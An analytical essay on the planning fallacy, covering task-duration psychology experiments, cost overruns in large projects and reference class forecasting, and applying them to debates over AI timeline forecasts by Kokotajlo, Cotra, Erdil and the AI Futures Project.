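Another explanation is that people do consult the past but remember it wrongly. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) found that people underestimate both how long past tasks took and how long future ones will take, and that the same factors affect both errors. This bias disappeared when the task was new to them. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) found that people tended to overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, which lasted up to 15 minutes.

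These results conflict with Buehler's less than they seem to, because Roy and Christenfeld asked how long the work itself would take, while Buehler and his colleagues asked when people would finish. Wiese and colleagues say that predictions of finishing dates are more prone to optimism because they also depend on interruptions, competing work and procrastination. The students' computer assignment is an extreme case. It needed about an hour of work but took them nearly a week to finish, so a better estimate of the working time would hardly have improved their predictions.

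### Doers and observers

If people are too optimistic because they are absorbed in their own plans, an outsider should be less optimistic. In their fifth study, Buehler and his colleagues had 123 new students judge the 41 people who had simply predicted a date for the computer assignment, with three observers for each person. Every observer knew the deadline and the person's own prediction. Some also read the person's thoughts about the assignment, some read how the person had usually finished past work, and some read both.

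The doers had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, so they were too optimistic by 1.3 days. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, which was too pessimistic by 1.7 days. The observers weren't better forecasters than the doers. The average size of their error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the doers, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Almost half of the observers mentioned the doer's past record, compared with 2.4% of the doers, and observers were about four times as likely to mention problems that might come up. But even observers who saw only the doer's thoughts and plans predicted 8.0 days, so having the record explains only a small part of their caution. It may matter more that observers were judging whether someone else's prediction was believable, instead of planning how to make it come true.

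Later research gives mixed support for this difference. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2013), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, compared people involved in a task with people who only watched. They concluded that the bias came from how much there was to remember about the task, not from involvement in it. This is evidence that observers are not always free of the bias, at least when they estimate how long the work itself takes. But Wiese and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which people who imagined their own task from an outsider's perspective were more willing to consider obstacles. The difference between doers and observers is therefore best supported for finishing dates, and for observers who have no stake in the outcome.

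The bias is widespread among people predicting their own work. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler writes that procrastinators and conscientious people both underestimate how long they will need, although conscientious people finish sooner. The bias also affects groups. A 1970 study cited by Buehler and his colleagues found that professional engineers consistently underestimated how long teams of technicians would take to overhaul equipment at power stations.

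### Overruns in large projects

Building projects are the most famous examples of missed plans. In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected it to open early in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

Flyvbjerg, who has spent decades collecting data on such projects, reported in 2006 that, adjusted for inflation, rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. He also found that forecasts hadn't become more accurate over 70 years. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) gives an average overrun of 28% for transport projects as a whole, with 86% costing more than planned.

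Delays tend to be smaller than cost overruns. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites an average cost overrun of 96% and an average delay of 45% for dams. The average delay is 23% for transport projects and 74% for hydroelectric power.

An average cost overrun can hide a minority of projects with much larger overruns. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, analysed 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six had a cost overrun of 200% on average and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. Those projects alone contribute about 33 percentage points to the average cost overrun, so the other five-sixths must have come in slightly under budget on average.

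A larger dataset shows the same pattern. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, obtained estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what its managers had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a small number went disastrously wrong. About 11% cost more than twice the estimate. Among those, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is roughly:

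share = (x / 2)^(−1.3)

Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 41% cost more than four times the estimate, and about 12% cost more than ten times. These shares follow a power law, a curve on which extreme results are far more common than on a bell curve. On this curve, the chance of doubling again stays the same, so a project that has already cost four times its estimate has a 41% chance of reaching eight times. Above ten times the estimate, there were even more projects than the curve predicts.

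Flyvbjerg and his colleagues think such long tails arise because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. If a payment system changes the format of its records, the accounting software that reads them may fail, and repairing it may break something else. Most faults stop spreading quickly, but a few set off long chains of repairs. They reproduced the pattern in a computer simulation, which shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't prove it.

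According to the same paper, an earlier study of 106 software projects at one company found that they took, on average, twice as long as estimated, and the worst took nearly seven times as long.

The median IT project in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* was on budget, but the typical project should overrun if the planning fallacy distorts every estimate. The estimates were usually for the most likely outcome, with little allowance for trouble. When a few outcomes are disastrous, the average cost will be higher than the most likely cost even if every manager is unbiased. Actual results are probably worse than those in the sample, because only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part and abandoned projects were left out. The planning fallacy fits transport better, since the typical transport project does overrun.

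### Honest optimism or deliberate understatement?

Planners sometimes know that an estimate is too low. One forecaster admitted in an interview with the transport researcher Martin Wachs to repeatedly lowering a project's expected cost and raising its expected number of passengers, to please a local official who was competing for a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and attracted fewer passengers than promised, the official blamed the staff's forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report later interviews in which another planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs," but added that politicians don't want to hear them because high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

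Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation. It differs from the planning fallacy because the planner's private estimate may be accurate. Even the Sydney Opera House may be a poor example of the fallacy, since Flyvbjerg and his colleagues say it was "built on lies". Honest optimism and deception can both affect the same project, but Flyvbjerg expects optimism to explain more of the error where political pressure is weak, and deception to explain more where it is strong.

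Overrun statistics combine honest optimism with deliberate underestimates, so they can't show how much of the error is honest. The average overrun of 44.7% on rail projects includes both honest mistakes by engineers and estimates lowered to win grants. The student experiments are better evidence of honest optimism, because the students had little to gain from predicting an early date, and warning them that someone would check their accuracy made no difference.

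Peter Love, a professor at Curtin University in Australia, and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui reject Flyvbjerg's account altogether. They argue that overruns come mostly from changes to a project's scope and from its complexity. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), they call the choice between error and lying a "false dichotomy". They also say that Flyvbjerg's original sample of 258 projects was unrepresentative, and that he exaggerates overruns by measuring them from the budget at the time of the decision to build, instead of from the later budget when the contractor signs.

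The size of a cost overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. In *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003), the managers of two Scandinavian links, the Great Belt and the Øresund, object to counting cost increases from design changes that politicians had approved, such as measures to protect the environment. The managers could hardly have prevented those increases, but someone who voted for a bridge on the basis of its original budget was still given too low a price. Studies also disagree about the size of the problem. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes one study with an average overrun of only 7.9%, and a Dutch study that found underestimates of 0 to 20% and little sign of strategic behaviour.

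In their reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors accept that their sample is unrepresentative but argue that it understates overruns, because well-run projects are more likely to have good records. They measure overruns from the budget at the decision to build because they want to know whether decision-makers had accurate information. They point out that 55 of the 58 Australian projects in one of Love's own studies overran, even measured from the contract. They agree that scope changes raise costs, but say planners know from experience that these changes will happen and still allow too little for them.

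The reply also says that honest errors would fall on both sides of the truth about equally often. But honest estimates of the most likely cost could still be too low more often than too high, because a project can cost five times its estimate but can't cost less than nothing. Governments that favour the cheaper of competing proposals will also tend to pick those with underestimated costs, even when the estimates as a whole are unbiased.

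Flyvbjerg's better argument is that predictions did not improve over 70 years, when honest professionals who kept making the same mistake should eventually have corrected it. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) answered in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy in such projects was collected and analysed with flawed methods.

In their review, Cantarelli and colleagues, who include people who have published with each side, call the science "far from settled" and cite work that explains overruns by both bias and error. The student experiments provide good evidence of bias. The data from large projects are good evidence that published estimates are too low, but much weaker evidence about why.

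### Reference class forecasting

Planners can correct an estimate without settling that argument. One way is reference class forecasting, a formal version of the outside view. A planner finds similar finished projects, works out how often and by how much they overran, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly.

Flyvbjerg describes what he considers its first practical use, in October 2004, on a plan for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup compared the plan with the UK government's figures for past rail projects. Half of those had overrun by no more than 40%, and 80% had overrun by no more than 57%. The consultants therefore calculated:

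- for a 50% chance of staying within budget, £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million
- for an 80% chance, £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

The promoters had already added 25% for things going wrong, but their total was still £37 million below the amount needed for an even chance of staying within budget. Ove Arup thought the higher figures might also be too low, because the government's percentages applied to projects at the point of approval and the tram was at an earlier stage.

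The calculation gives a range of budgets, each with a probability that it will be enough, and the right one depends on who is paying. A government that funds hundreds of projects can use the 50% figure, since savings on some will pay for overruns on others. A city building only one tram line may want the 80% figure.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on the method, and most of the tests they describe were favourable. It improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, but a study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. Among 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have prevented some bad investments but also ruled out some good ones. In a simulation, combining the reference class with a model of the particular project produced a smaller error than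 using either alone. This suggests that the outside view works best as a correction to a detailed forecast.

The choice of reference class can change the forecast. A broad class, such as all road projects, provides plenty of data but includes many projects unlike the new one, while a narrow class may contain too few projects to give a reliable forecast. Flyvbjerg thinks the method helps most with projects that are new to an organisation but use familiar technology, such as a city's first metro. He acknowledges that it is harder to apply to unfamiliar technology, because there may be few comparable projects, and that it can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the reference class.

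## Does the planning fallacy apply to AI forecasts, and how much delay should it add?

People commit the planning fallacy when they estimate how long a project will take by imagining its steps and assuming they will go to plan. Some AI forecasts are made this way and are probably too early. Others extend a measured trend, and it is less clear that these should be moved later too. Planners used reference class forecasting for the Edinburgh tram, estimating its likely overrun from similar finished projects, but we can't work out how much delay to add to AI forecasts this way because there are no finished AGI projects to compare.

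### The argument over Hofstadter's law

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil argued about this in a written conversation that Habryka hosted in 2023. Cotra told Kokotajlo that his scenarios made sense and that she gave them a lot of weight, but that others were possible and his timetable left "little room for Hofstadter's law". She thought his median scenario was about half as likely as he did. Erdil added that he had the same criticism of Cotra, because her 13-year forecast looked as hurried to him as a 4-year forecast did to her. Habryka's summary credits the complaint about Hofstadter's law to Erdil, but the transcript shows that Cotra made it first.

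Cotra had already suspected Kokotajlo of assuming that something must be only a few years away because he could see how to do it. Her example was driverless cars. Five or ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving except in rare situations, but engineers then needed bigger vision systems and years of tinkering to handle those situations.

Kokotajlo suggested that he disagreed with Cotra and Erdil about how to apply Hofstadter's law. They seemed to him to treat it as a reason to multiply a forecast, while he thought it was "more like 'add three years.'" Erdil agreed that he would multiply, whatever the subject of the forecast, and said that adding a fixed number of years seemed pretty bad without a strong reason specific to that subject.

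Kokotajlo reasoned that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, which affects forecasts based mainly on imagining a series of steps. He thought it doesn't affect those based mainly on extending a trend. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, doesn't halve the slope of the line in case things take longer than expected.

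He also thought that the earliest dates came mostly from imagined steps and the later ones mostly from trends, so he corrected only the early ones. He could quite easily picture AGI arriving in 2025, then two years away. Since things take longer than he expects, he doubled that to four years, which is roughly how he reached his median of 2027. He was open to adding a few more years but thought adding 15 was very implausible.

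Kokotajlo accepted that he was prone to the planning fallacy. Earlier in the conversation he had blamed it for his mistaken belief that AI companies would move faster. The disagreement was about how large the correction should be and which forecasts need it.

### A forecast made of steps

Later in the conversation, Kokotajlo wrote out a scenario that began with a better model in early 2024 and ended with superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. He has since said that it was a thought experiment and not his median prediction. He asked the others how likely they would think AGI by 2027 if the scenario came true up to each stage. Habryka records these answers:

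| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A better model than GPT-4, early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| The model becomes a general assistant, autumn 2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A still bigger and better model, early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions of people treat AI as a co-worker, autumn 2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does nearly all of a company's AI research, early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |

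Cotra's probability rises fairly evenly. She found the whole story plausible, but thought that any stage might need more computing power or more tedious engineering than Kokotajlo allowed for. Ordinary projects run late in the same way. If each of six stages has a 90% chance of finishing on time, and delays at one stage don't affect the others, the chance that all six finish on time is only 53%.

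Most of Erdil's increase comes at the last stage, when AI goes from being a useful co-worker to doing the research almost alone. He doubted that more of the same work would make AI that capable on any schedule close to Kokotajlo's. Correcting for slow progress through the stages therefore wouldn't resolve his objection.

### Adding or multiplying

The next table applies both corrections to the forecasts from 2023. Doubling stands in for Erdil's method, though he didn't name a number.

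| Forecast in 2023 | Add three years | Double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Kokotajlo's early scenario) | 5 years | 4 years |
| 4 years (Kokotajlo's median) | 7 years | 8 years |
| 13 years (Cotra's median) | 16 years | 26 years |
| 40 years (Erdil's median) | 43 years | 80 years |

The choice between doubling the time remaining and adding three years makes a difference of a year for Kokotajlo and a decade for Cotra. Adding three years is the larger correction for forecasts of less than three years. In November 2026, someone who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2027 was forecasting almost 14 months ahead. Doubling that time moves the forecast to February 2029, and adding three years moves it to the end of 2030.

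Doubling the longer forecasts probably counts some delays twice. Cotra and Erdil had already allowed for unexpected trouble, which is partly why their medians were so late. Taken literally, Hofstadter's law can't produce a date, because under it, any allowance for delay is too small. A forecaster who doubled 4 years to 8 would then have to double 8 to 16, and so on indefinitely.

Studies of real delays favour multiplying the predicted time over adding a fixed delay. In experiments by Buehler and his colleagues, honours theses ran over by many more days than academic work planned for the coming week, but the ratios of actual to predicted time were similar, at 1.6 and 1.8. For large projects, the average ratio ranges from about 1.2 for transport to 2 for software at one company.

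A forecaster who has only imagined the steps could therefore reasonably multiply the time remaining by between 1.2 and 2. By that standard, Kokotajlo's doubling of his two-year scenario was a fairly large correction. A forecast for the end of 2027, made in November 2026, would move to between March 2028 and February 2029. But these multipliers come mostly from tasks people already knew how to do, such as writing a thesis or laying a railway, and may be too small for a project that requires new ideas.

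One estimate of the delay multiplier comes from AI forecasting itself. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project compared events with its scenario *AI 2027* and estimated that reality was moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, everything would take a third longer and the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, everything would take two-thirds longer and it would arrive in early 2028. This is a single scenario, and the group graded its own work, but the delay it suggests is of the same order as delays in ordinary projects.

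### How errors change a trend forecast

Whether to add or multiply has a clearer answer when the forecast extends a trend. The extrapolation of time horizons from May 2026 has the form:

T = D × log₂(H / h)

T is the time until AI reaches H, the horizon that the forecaster considers sufficient. D is the doubling time and h is the present horizon. If D is 4 months, h is 3.1 hours and H is one working month, T is 23 months. The table changes one or two of these inputs.

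| Change | Months from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | April 2028 |
| Threshold ten times higher | 36 | May 2029 |
| Half the slope, so that D is 8 months | 46 | March 2030 |
| Threshold of 100 working years | 64 | September 2031 |
| Half the slope and a threshold ten times higher | 73 | June 2032 |

Erdil's method multiplies the whole wait, which is the right correction if the forecast has the slope wrong. If the threshold is wrong, the right correction is to add a fixed number of months, as Kokotajlo's method does. Setting the threshold ten times too low, for example, makes the forecast only 13 months too early, because the horizon grows tenfold in that time.

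Kokotajlo is very unsure about the threshold. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he asked whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month at 80% reliability or one of 100 years. The second threshold is 1,200 times as high as the first, but on this trend it delays the forecast by less than three and a half years. This assumes that growth stays exponential. If horizons level off before they reach the threshold, or if no finite horizon is enough, the formula's date is meaningless.

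Mistakes about the threshold shift the forecast date much more when the trend is slower. Cotra admired Hans Moravec for forecasting AI from the growth of computing power. Erdil, who was less impressed, understood second-hand that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If AI reaches that level around 2037, it will have taken 49 years rather than 22. Even if it does so in 2030, the wait will have been almost twice as long as Moravec expected.

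Moravec's method still allowed a large error, because he also had to guess how much computing power would be enough. If computing power doubled every two years, setting the requirement a thousand times too low would make the forecast 20 years too early. On a trend that doubles every four months, the same mistake would make it 40 months too early. Short timelines are less sensitive to this mistake mainly because they use such a steep trend.

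### Do trends already include the delays?

The best reason not to halve the slope of the time-horizon trend is that it already reflects past delays. The researchers whose work produced the trend had failed training runs, late chip deliveries and ideas that didn't work. If such problems continue at the same rate, the trend will continue too, and adding more delay to the forecast would count them twice.

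The record since August 2025 supports Kokotajlo on this point. Extending the old seven-month doubling time from GPT-5's 80% horizon gives a forecast of roughly an hour for May 2026, and halving the slope as a precaution would have lowered it to 39 minutes. METR measured just over three hours, so the original forecast was already too low and halving the slope would have increased the error. Nine months of one trend can't show that halving would be wrong in future, but so far there is no sign that extending this trend makes forecasts too optimistic.

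However, the trend includes past obstacles only to the extent that they mattered in the past. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead considers two obstacles, that AI agents judge poorly what is true and that they fail to do what people want. He explains that the trend should already include their effects, because both have reduced how much AI speeds up programmers. But if technical skill improves faster than judgement and reliability, and useful work requires all three, the weaker abilities will hold progress back more and more.

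The trend also depends on growing inputs. In 2023, Cotra said that for a few years AI companies could train much larger models just by spending more on chips that were already available, which forecasters call a compute overhang. After that, larger training runs would require new chip factories, more equipment for them and bigger data centres. Habryka records her estimate of a 25% chance that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs within three or four years, while the spending was still relatively easy. After that period, the trend would depend on construction schedules, and the people who make them are prone to the planning fallacy.

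### What forecasters still have to imagine

Even a forecast that starts from a trend usually includes imagined steps, such as turning an AI that passes the threshold on a benchmark into a system that a company can rely on. In early 2025, one commenter on the conversation that Habryka hosted guessed that AI's unreliability would delay its usefulness by at most one or two decades, and another guessed one to five years. Nobody can derive either guess from a graph of time horizons.

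Forecasting models contain imagined mechanisms too. The first model behind *AI 2027* extended METR's time horizons and then added assumptions about how much AI would speed up research. With median values for all its inputs, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The replacement in December 2025 predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to several corrections:

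- about two years because AI helped less with research before reaching the milestone, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and partly because it had a bug
- about a year because the new model includes the chips needed for experiments
- about a year because it assumes slower growth in computing power and staff
- about a year because of new estimates of other inputs, mostly to do with time horizons

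Each group of corrections made the date later, as one would expect if people overlook obstacles more often than they overlook help. Counting from April 2025, when the project published the scenario, the wait grew from 21 months to 80, almost four times as long. This change is larger than most of the delays in the psychology experiments, and the forecast relied heavily on a trend.

The correction may also have gone too far. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a demanding milestone, in 2027. If they are right, the flawed model's date was more accurate than its replacement's. Fixing mistakes that all push a forecast in one direction can make it worse when other parts are too pessimistic.

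Kokotajlo's reply therefore holds for the slope of a measured trend, but it doesn't cover the choice of threshold or the work needed to turn a capable model into a dependable one. A tenfold error in the threshold would add about a year. Making systems dependable could add a few months or several years, depending on how much of that work AI does. An allowance of one to three years for the two together is reasonable, but adding 15 years would require a different argument.

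### Are the forecasters doers or observers?

In the student experiments, people predicted their own finishing dates too optimistically, while outside observers predicted dates that were too late. In 2023, Kokotajlo was forecasting work he took part in, since he was on an OpenAI team that was trying to make AI more capable. According to the AI Futures Project, his median fell from 2029 to 2027 when he joined the company in late 2022. But ChatGPT came out at about the same time, and he still gave 2027 in January 2025, after he had left, so the timing alone can't show that working at the company made him optimistic.

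In early 2025 Cotra wrote that AI company employees had the most hands-on experience, but that some of them had wrongly forecast AGI for dates from 2020 to 2025. She found this unsurprising, given their incentives and the people around them. Habryka relays her account that she instead deferred heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they used the best AI systems regularly and had thought carefully about the arguments. These engineers know the work well and don't have to defend a company's schedule.

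The members of the AI Futures Project are observers in the sense that they don't build frontier AI. But they have published prominent forecasts, and they draw on surveys of staff at Anthropic, who do build it. If those employees overestimate how much AI helps them, the forecasts will reflect some of their optimism. Extending the trend in the survey answers reduces this problem only if the employees exaggerate by a constant amount.

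Observers can be biased for reasons other than the planning fallacy. In 2021 Lifland had a median of 2060, partly because he thought people with short timelines were more likely to enter AI safety, and so discounted the views of people in the field. In mid-2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035. He told readers of the AI Futures Project that he no longer remembers exactly why, but that it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Those people may have had good arguments, or he may have absorbed their opinion. Comparing AI with past projects that ran late wouldn't show which happened.

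Another difference from the students is that several companies are trying to build AGI, and the forecast concerns whichever succeeds first. A competitor can therefore make up for one company's bad planning, while a student has to finish the thesis alone. If four companies each had a 30% chance of meeting a date, about the same as the honours students had, and their chances were independent, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would meet it. The true figure would be lower, because a chip shortage or a missing idea would delay all of them together.

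People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which is a good reason to discount an executive's prediction about their own company. It is a weaker reason to discount an outsider's extrapolation, and it is no evidence for the latest forecast dates.

### Doubt about a four-year forecast

Cotra had another reason for expecting Kokotajlo's dates to slip. They agreed about many of AI's weaknesses, such as trouble with learning new skills and with unusual inputs, and that engineers would probably find ways around them, but disagreed about whether this would take more than four years. She pointed out that uncertainty about any of these problems pushes towards a later date, because there is "little room for it to push in the other direction". Faster progress than expected can bring the date forward by at most four years, while setbacks can delay it by decades.

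Erdil asked why the same reasoning didn't apply to twenty years. Cotra replied that it wouldn't be insane to do so, but that history has many more examples of big, difficult changes across a whole society in twenty years than in four. Habryka doesn't record a reply from Erdil.

Her answer makes sense if doubt about an argument should move people towards what they would expect without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with no theory of AI gives a 2% chance that a new technology will transform society within four years and a 25% chance within twenty. If the argument for AI turns out to be worthless, a forecaster who gave 50% for four years should drop to 2%, while one who gave 50% for twenty years should drop only to 25%. The same amount of doubt should therefore matter more for a very short forecast.

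Doubt can also widen a forecast without making its median later. In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his median the same but widened his forecast on both sides. He gave a 9% chance that things would go crazy by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050.

Lifland's adjustments also went in both directions. He moved his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's date, mostly to allow for mistakes and limits that he couldn't identify. But his median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, as the AI Futures Project reported in January 2026. He expected the later stages to go faster than the model predicted because it left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

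Three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in response to new evidence, and that Lifland had moved his earlier by a similar amount. Lifland's revision roughly cancelled the delay he had added for unknown problems.

### How doubt about the model enters

The adjustments discussed so far add months to a forecast or multiply its length. Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Cotra is different, because he gave only a 50% chance that their kind of model, based on computing power, was basically right. If that kind of model is wrong, he can't correct its date by adding a delay and needs another way to forecast.

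The usual method is to average the probabilities, weighting each by how much the forecaster trusts its source. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of AGI within ten years. If the model is wrong, the forecaster falls back on a default of 10%. With equal trust in both:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

The model's median was less than ten years away, but the combined median is more than ten, even though the forecaster hasn't changed any step or slope inside the model. The forecaster would have to trust the model at least 57% to keep the chance within ten years at 50% or more. With 80% trust, the chance is 66%.

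This kind of doubt lowers the probability of early dates without ruling them out. If a model gives a 30% chance of AGI within three years and the default gives almost none, weighting them equally gives about 15%. Doubling every date in the model instead could reduce the chance to well below 15%, depending on the shape of the model's probability curve. Someone who mixes models therefore still has a strong reason to prepare for early arrival, even if their median date is late.

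Most of the 27 years between Erdil's median of 2063 and Cotra's of 2036 came from his doubt about the computing-power model, and the planning fallacy has little to do with it. If he had been sure of the model, he would have roughly shared Cotra's median. Because he gave it only half the weight, its 50% probability for 2036 contributed 25%, and the default should have added a little more. The default assumed a much longer wait, which moved his median to 2063.

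Cotra thought Erdil should trust the model more. The hypothesis that more computing power leads to AGI covers several routes, including agents built from language models, simulations of evolution and messier combinations, so it deserves more credence than any one of them. She might have started at 50% credence in it herself, but AI had become much more interesting as computing power grew, and she thought this should move people strongly towards the hypothesis.

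Erdil accepted that the hypothesis was broad but still wouldn't put its probability much above 50%. He expected more computing power to make AI more interesting even if it couldn't produce AGI, so such progress was only weak evidence that it could. He also found it quite plausible that he was missing something important, though each specific possibility he could name seemed unlikely.

Cotra gave Kokotajlo's scenario a 25% probability, while he gave it 50%, and she remarked that it is hard to argue about such a small difference in evidence. By Bayes' rule, one observation that is three times as likely if the scenario is right as if it is wrong would move someone from 25% to 50%. Since 2023, METR's time-horizon measurements and AI's results in mathematics have probably provided at least that much support for the computing-power view in general. They provide less support for particular dates,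 because AI could improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check and still lack research judgement.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project discount their own model by less than Erdil did. In August 2026, the model's forecast using Halstead's inputs was a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project reported that he thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. This is equivalent to giving the model 80% weight and a default forecast 20% weight, where the default is a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

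These forecasters published wide ranges at the beginning of 2026. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Lifland's final forecast was a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His model had put the 90% date at 2062, but he moved it later. A correction of one to three years for the planning fallacy is small compared with the almost 58 years between his 10% and 90% dates.

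### Planning for a range of dates

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should hold a broad distribution over AI timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones, partly because well-informed people have disagreed for years. A forecaster who gives a narrow range has to assume that almost all of the others are wrong, although they come from different fields, know different things, and presumably each have some chance of seeing more clearly. Many of them also have broad distributions themselves. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to average the curves that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil drew in 2023.

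That argument is strong against near-certainty, but it doesn't make all forecasts equally good. The three curves from 2023 predate three years of evidence. Someone who has studied the newest evidence can reasonably give old forecasts less weight and still have a range of many years.

Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast into American presidential terms to show that a single date is a poor guide to planning. The forecast gives a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts will arrive in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. It would be unprepared if the AI came earlier and would miss opportunities if it came later.

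People can also use broad uncertainty as an excuse not to prepare. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because experts also consider it credible that it won't. Waiting until the date becomes clearer is another mistake. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are almost under way, when only hurried and crude responses would still be possible.

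He recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. People who already work on AI safety may hedge too much, to the point of betting on an early date.

A later date also changes which preparations are useful. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as in 2026. By 2035, a financial crash could have removed some of today's leading companies, China could have built its own strong chip industry, and high unemployment could have changed public opinion about regulation. Plans that depend on knowing particular officials or executives would lose much of their value, but new research fields, organisations and well-trained students would have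 had time to become useful.

Ord uses a book as an example of a project that takes several years. It needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to have an effect. In March he gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If its arrival would make the book worthless, this risk reduces the book's expected value by about 20%.

Someone who accepts the shorter timelines of November 2026 can repeat the calculation with a different probability, and at 50% the book keeps half its value. Work on AI safety may also do more good now than later because fewer people are doing it now, and Ord says this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. But a person's best option is often several times better than their second-best. Ord guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the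 time after allowing for AI timelines.

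## Will large coordinated projects slow AI down?

Sceptics of short timelines often argue that something as big as AGI can't arrive quickly because big projects run late. This argument combines three claims: that large organisations are slow to turn inventions into working systems, that data centres and chip factories take years to build, and that governments may slow the work down or take it over. So far, organisational friction has probably delayed AI companies by a few years at most, and late data centres have delayed them by months. Governments have hardly slowed AI development yet, but they could delay it by much longer than either.

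### Schlep inside AI companies

Forecasters use "schlep" to mean the tedious engineering and organisational work that makes a promising system usable. For a large language model, this includes splitting the model across thousands of chips without leaving many of them idle, handling long documents efficiently, and tuning the model after its main training run. In the 2023 conversation that Habryka hosted, Cotra strongly suspected that even half the step from one version of GPT to the next had taken hard work on many such problems.

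Kokotajlo had assumed that if there was a fastest route to AGI, at least one company would pursue it eagerly. Besides the planning fallacy, he blamed this mistake on treating AI companies like an efficient market, in which somebody always takes a good opportunity. He now thought that tedious work and a lack of conviction, not necessarily a lack of computing power, could hold companies back over the next five years. But he expected these obstacles to delay AGI by only a few years, because they don't change how much computing power AGI requires.

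Companies neglected some opportunities. In early 2025, one commenter on the conversation was surprised that companies had shown so little interest in AI agents, and added that they were often warier than outsiders of letting agents act freely on their machines.

Hiring more people doesn't reduce schlep proportionally. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up their colleagues' time while they learn the work, and everyone has more people to coordinate with. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950.

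AI workers would avoid some of these coordination problems. A thousand copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so nobody has to train each of them separately. But however many copies there were, they would still have to share results, avoid duplicating work, and wait for experiments to finish.

Suppose a research project takes twelve months, including four months of training runs that have to happen in order because the design of each run depends on the results of the previous one. If AI did the other eight months' work ten times as fast, the project would still take 4.8 months, making it only 2.5 times as fast. Even unlimited labour couldn't finish it in less than four months, unless the researchers found a way to learn as much from shorter runs.

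Kokotajlo expected companies to avoid much of the delay by using rough AI systems internally and having them do much of the tedious work. He guessed that his own team at OpenAI could work about ten times as fast if it had AI engineers that thought ten times as fast as people, although this wouldn't bring new chips any sooner.

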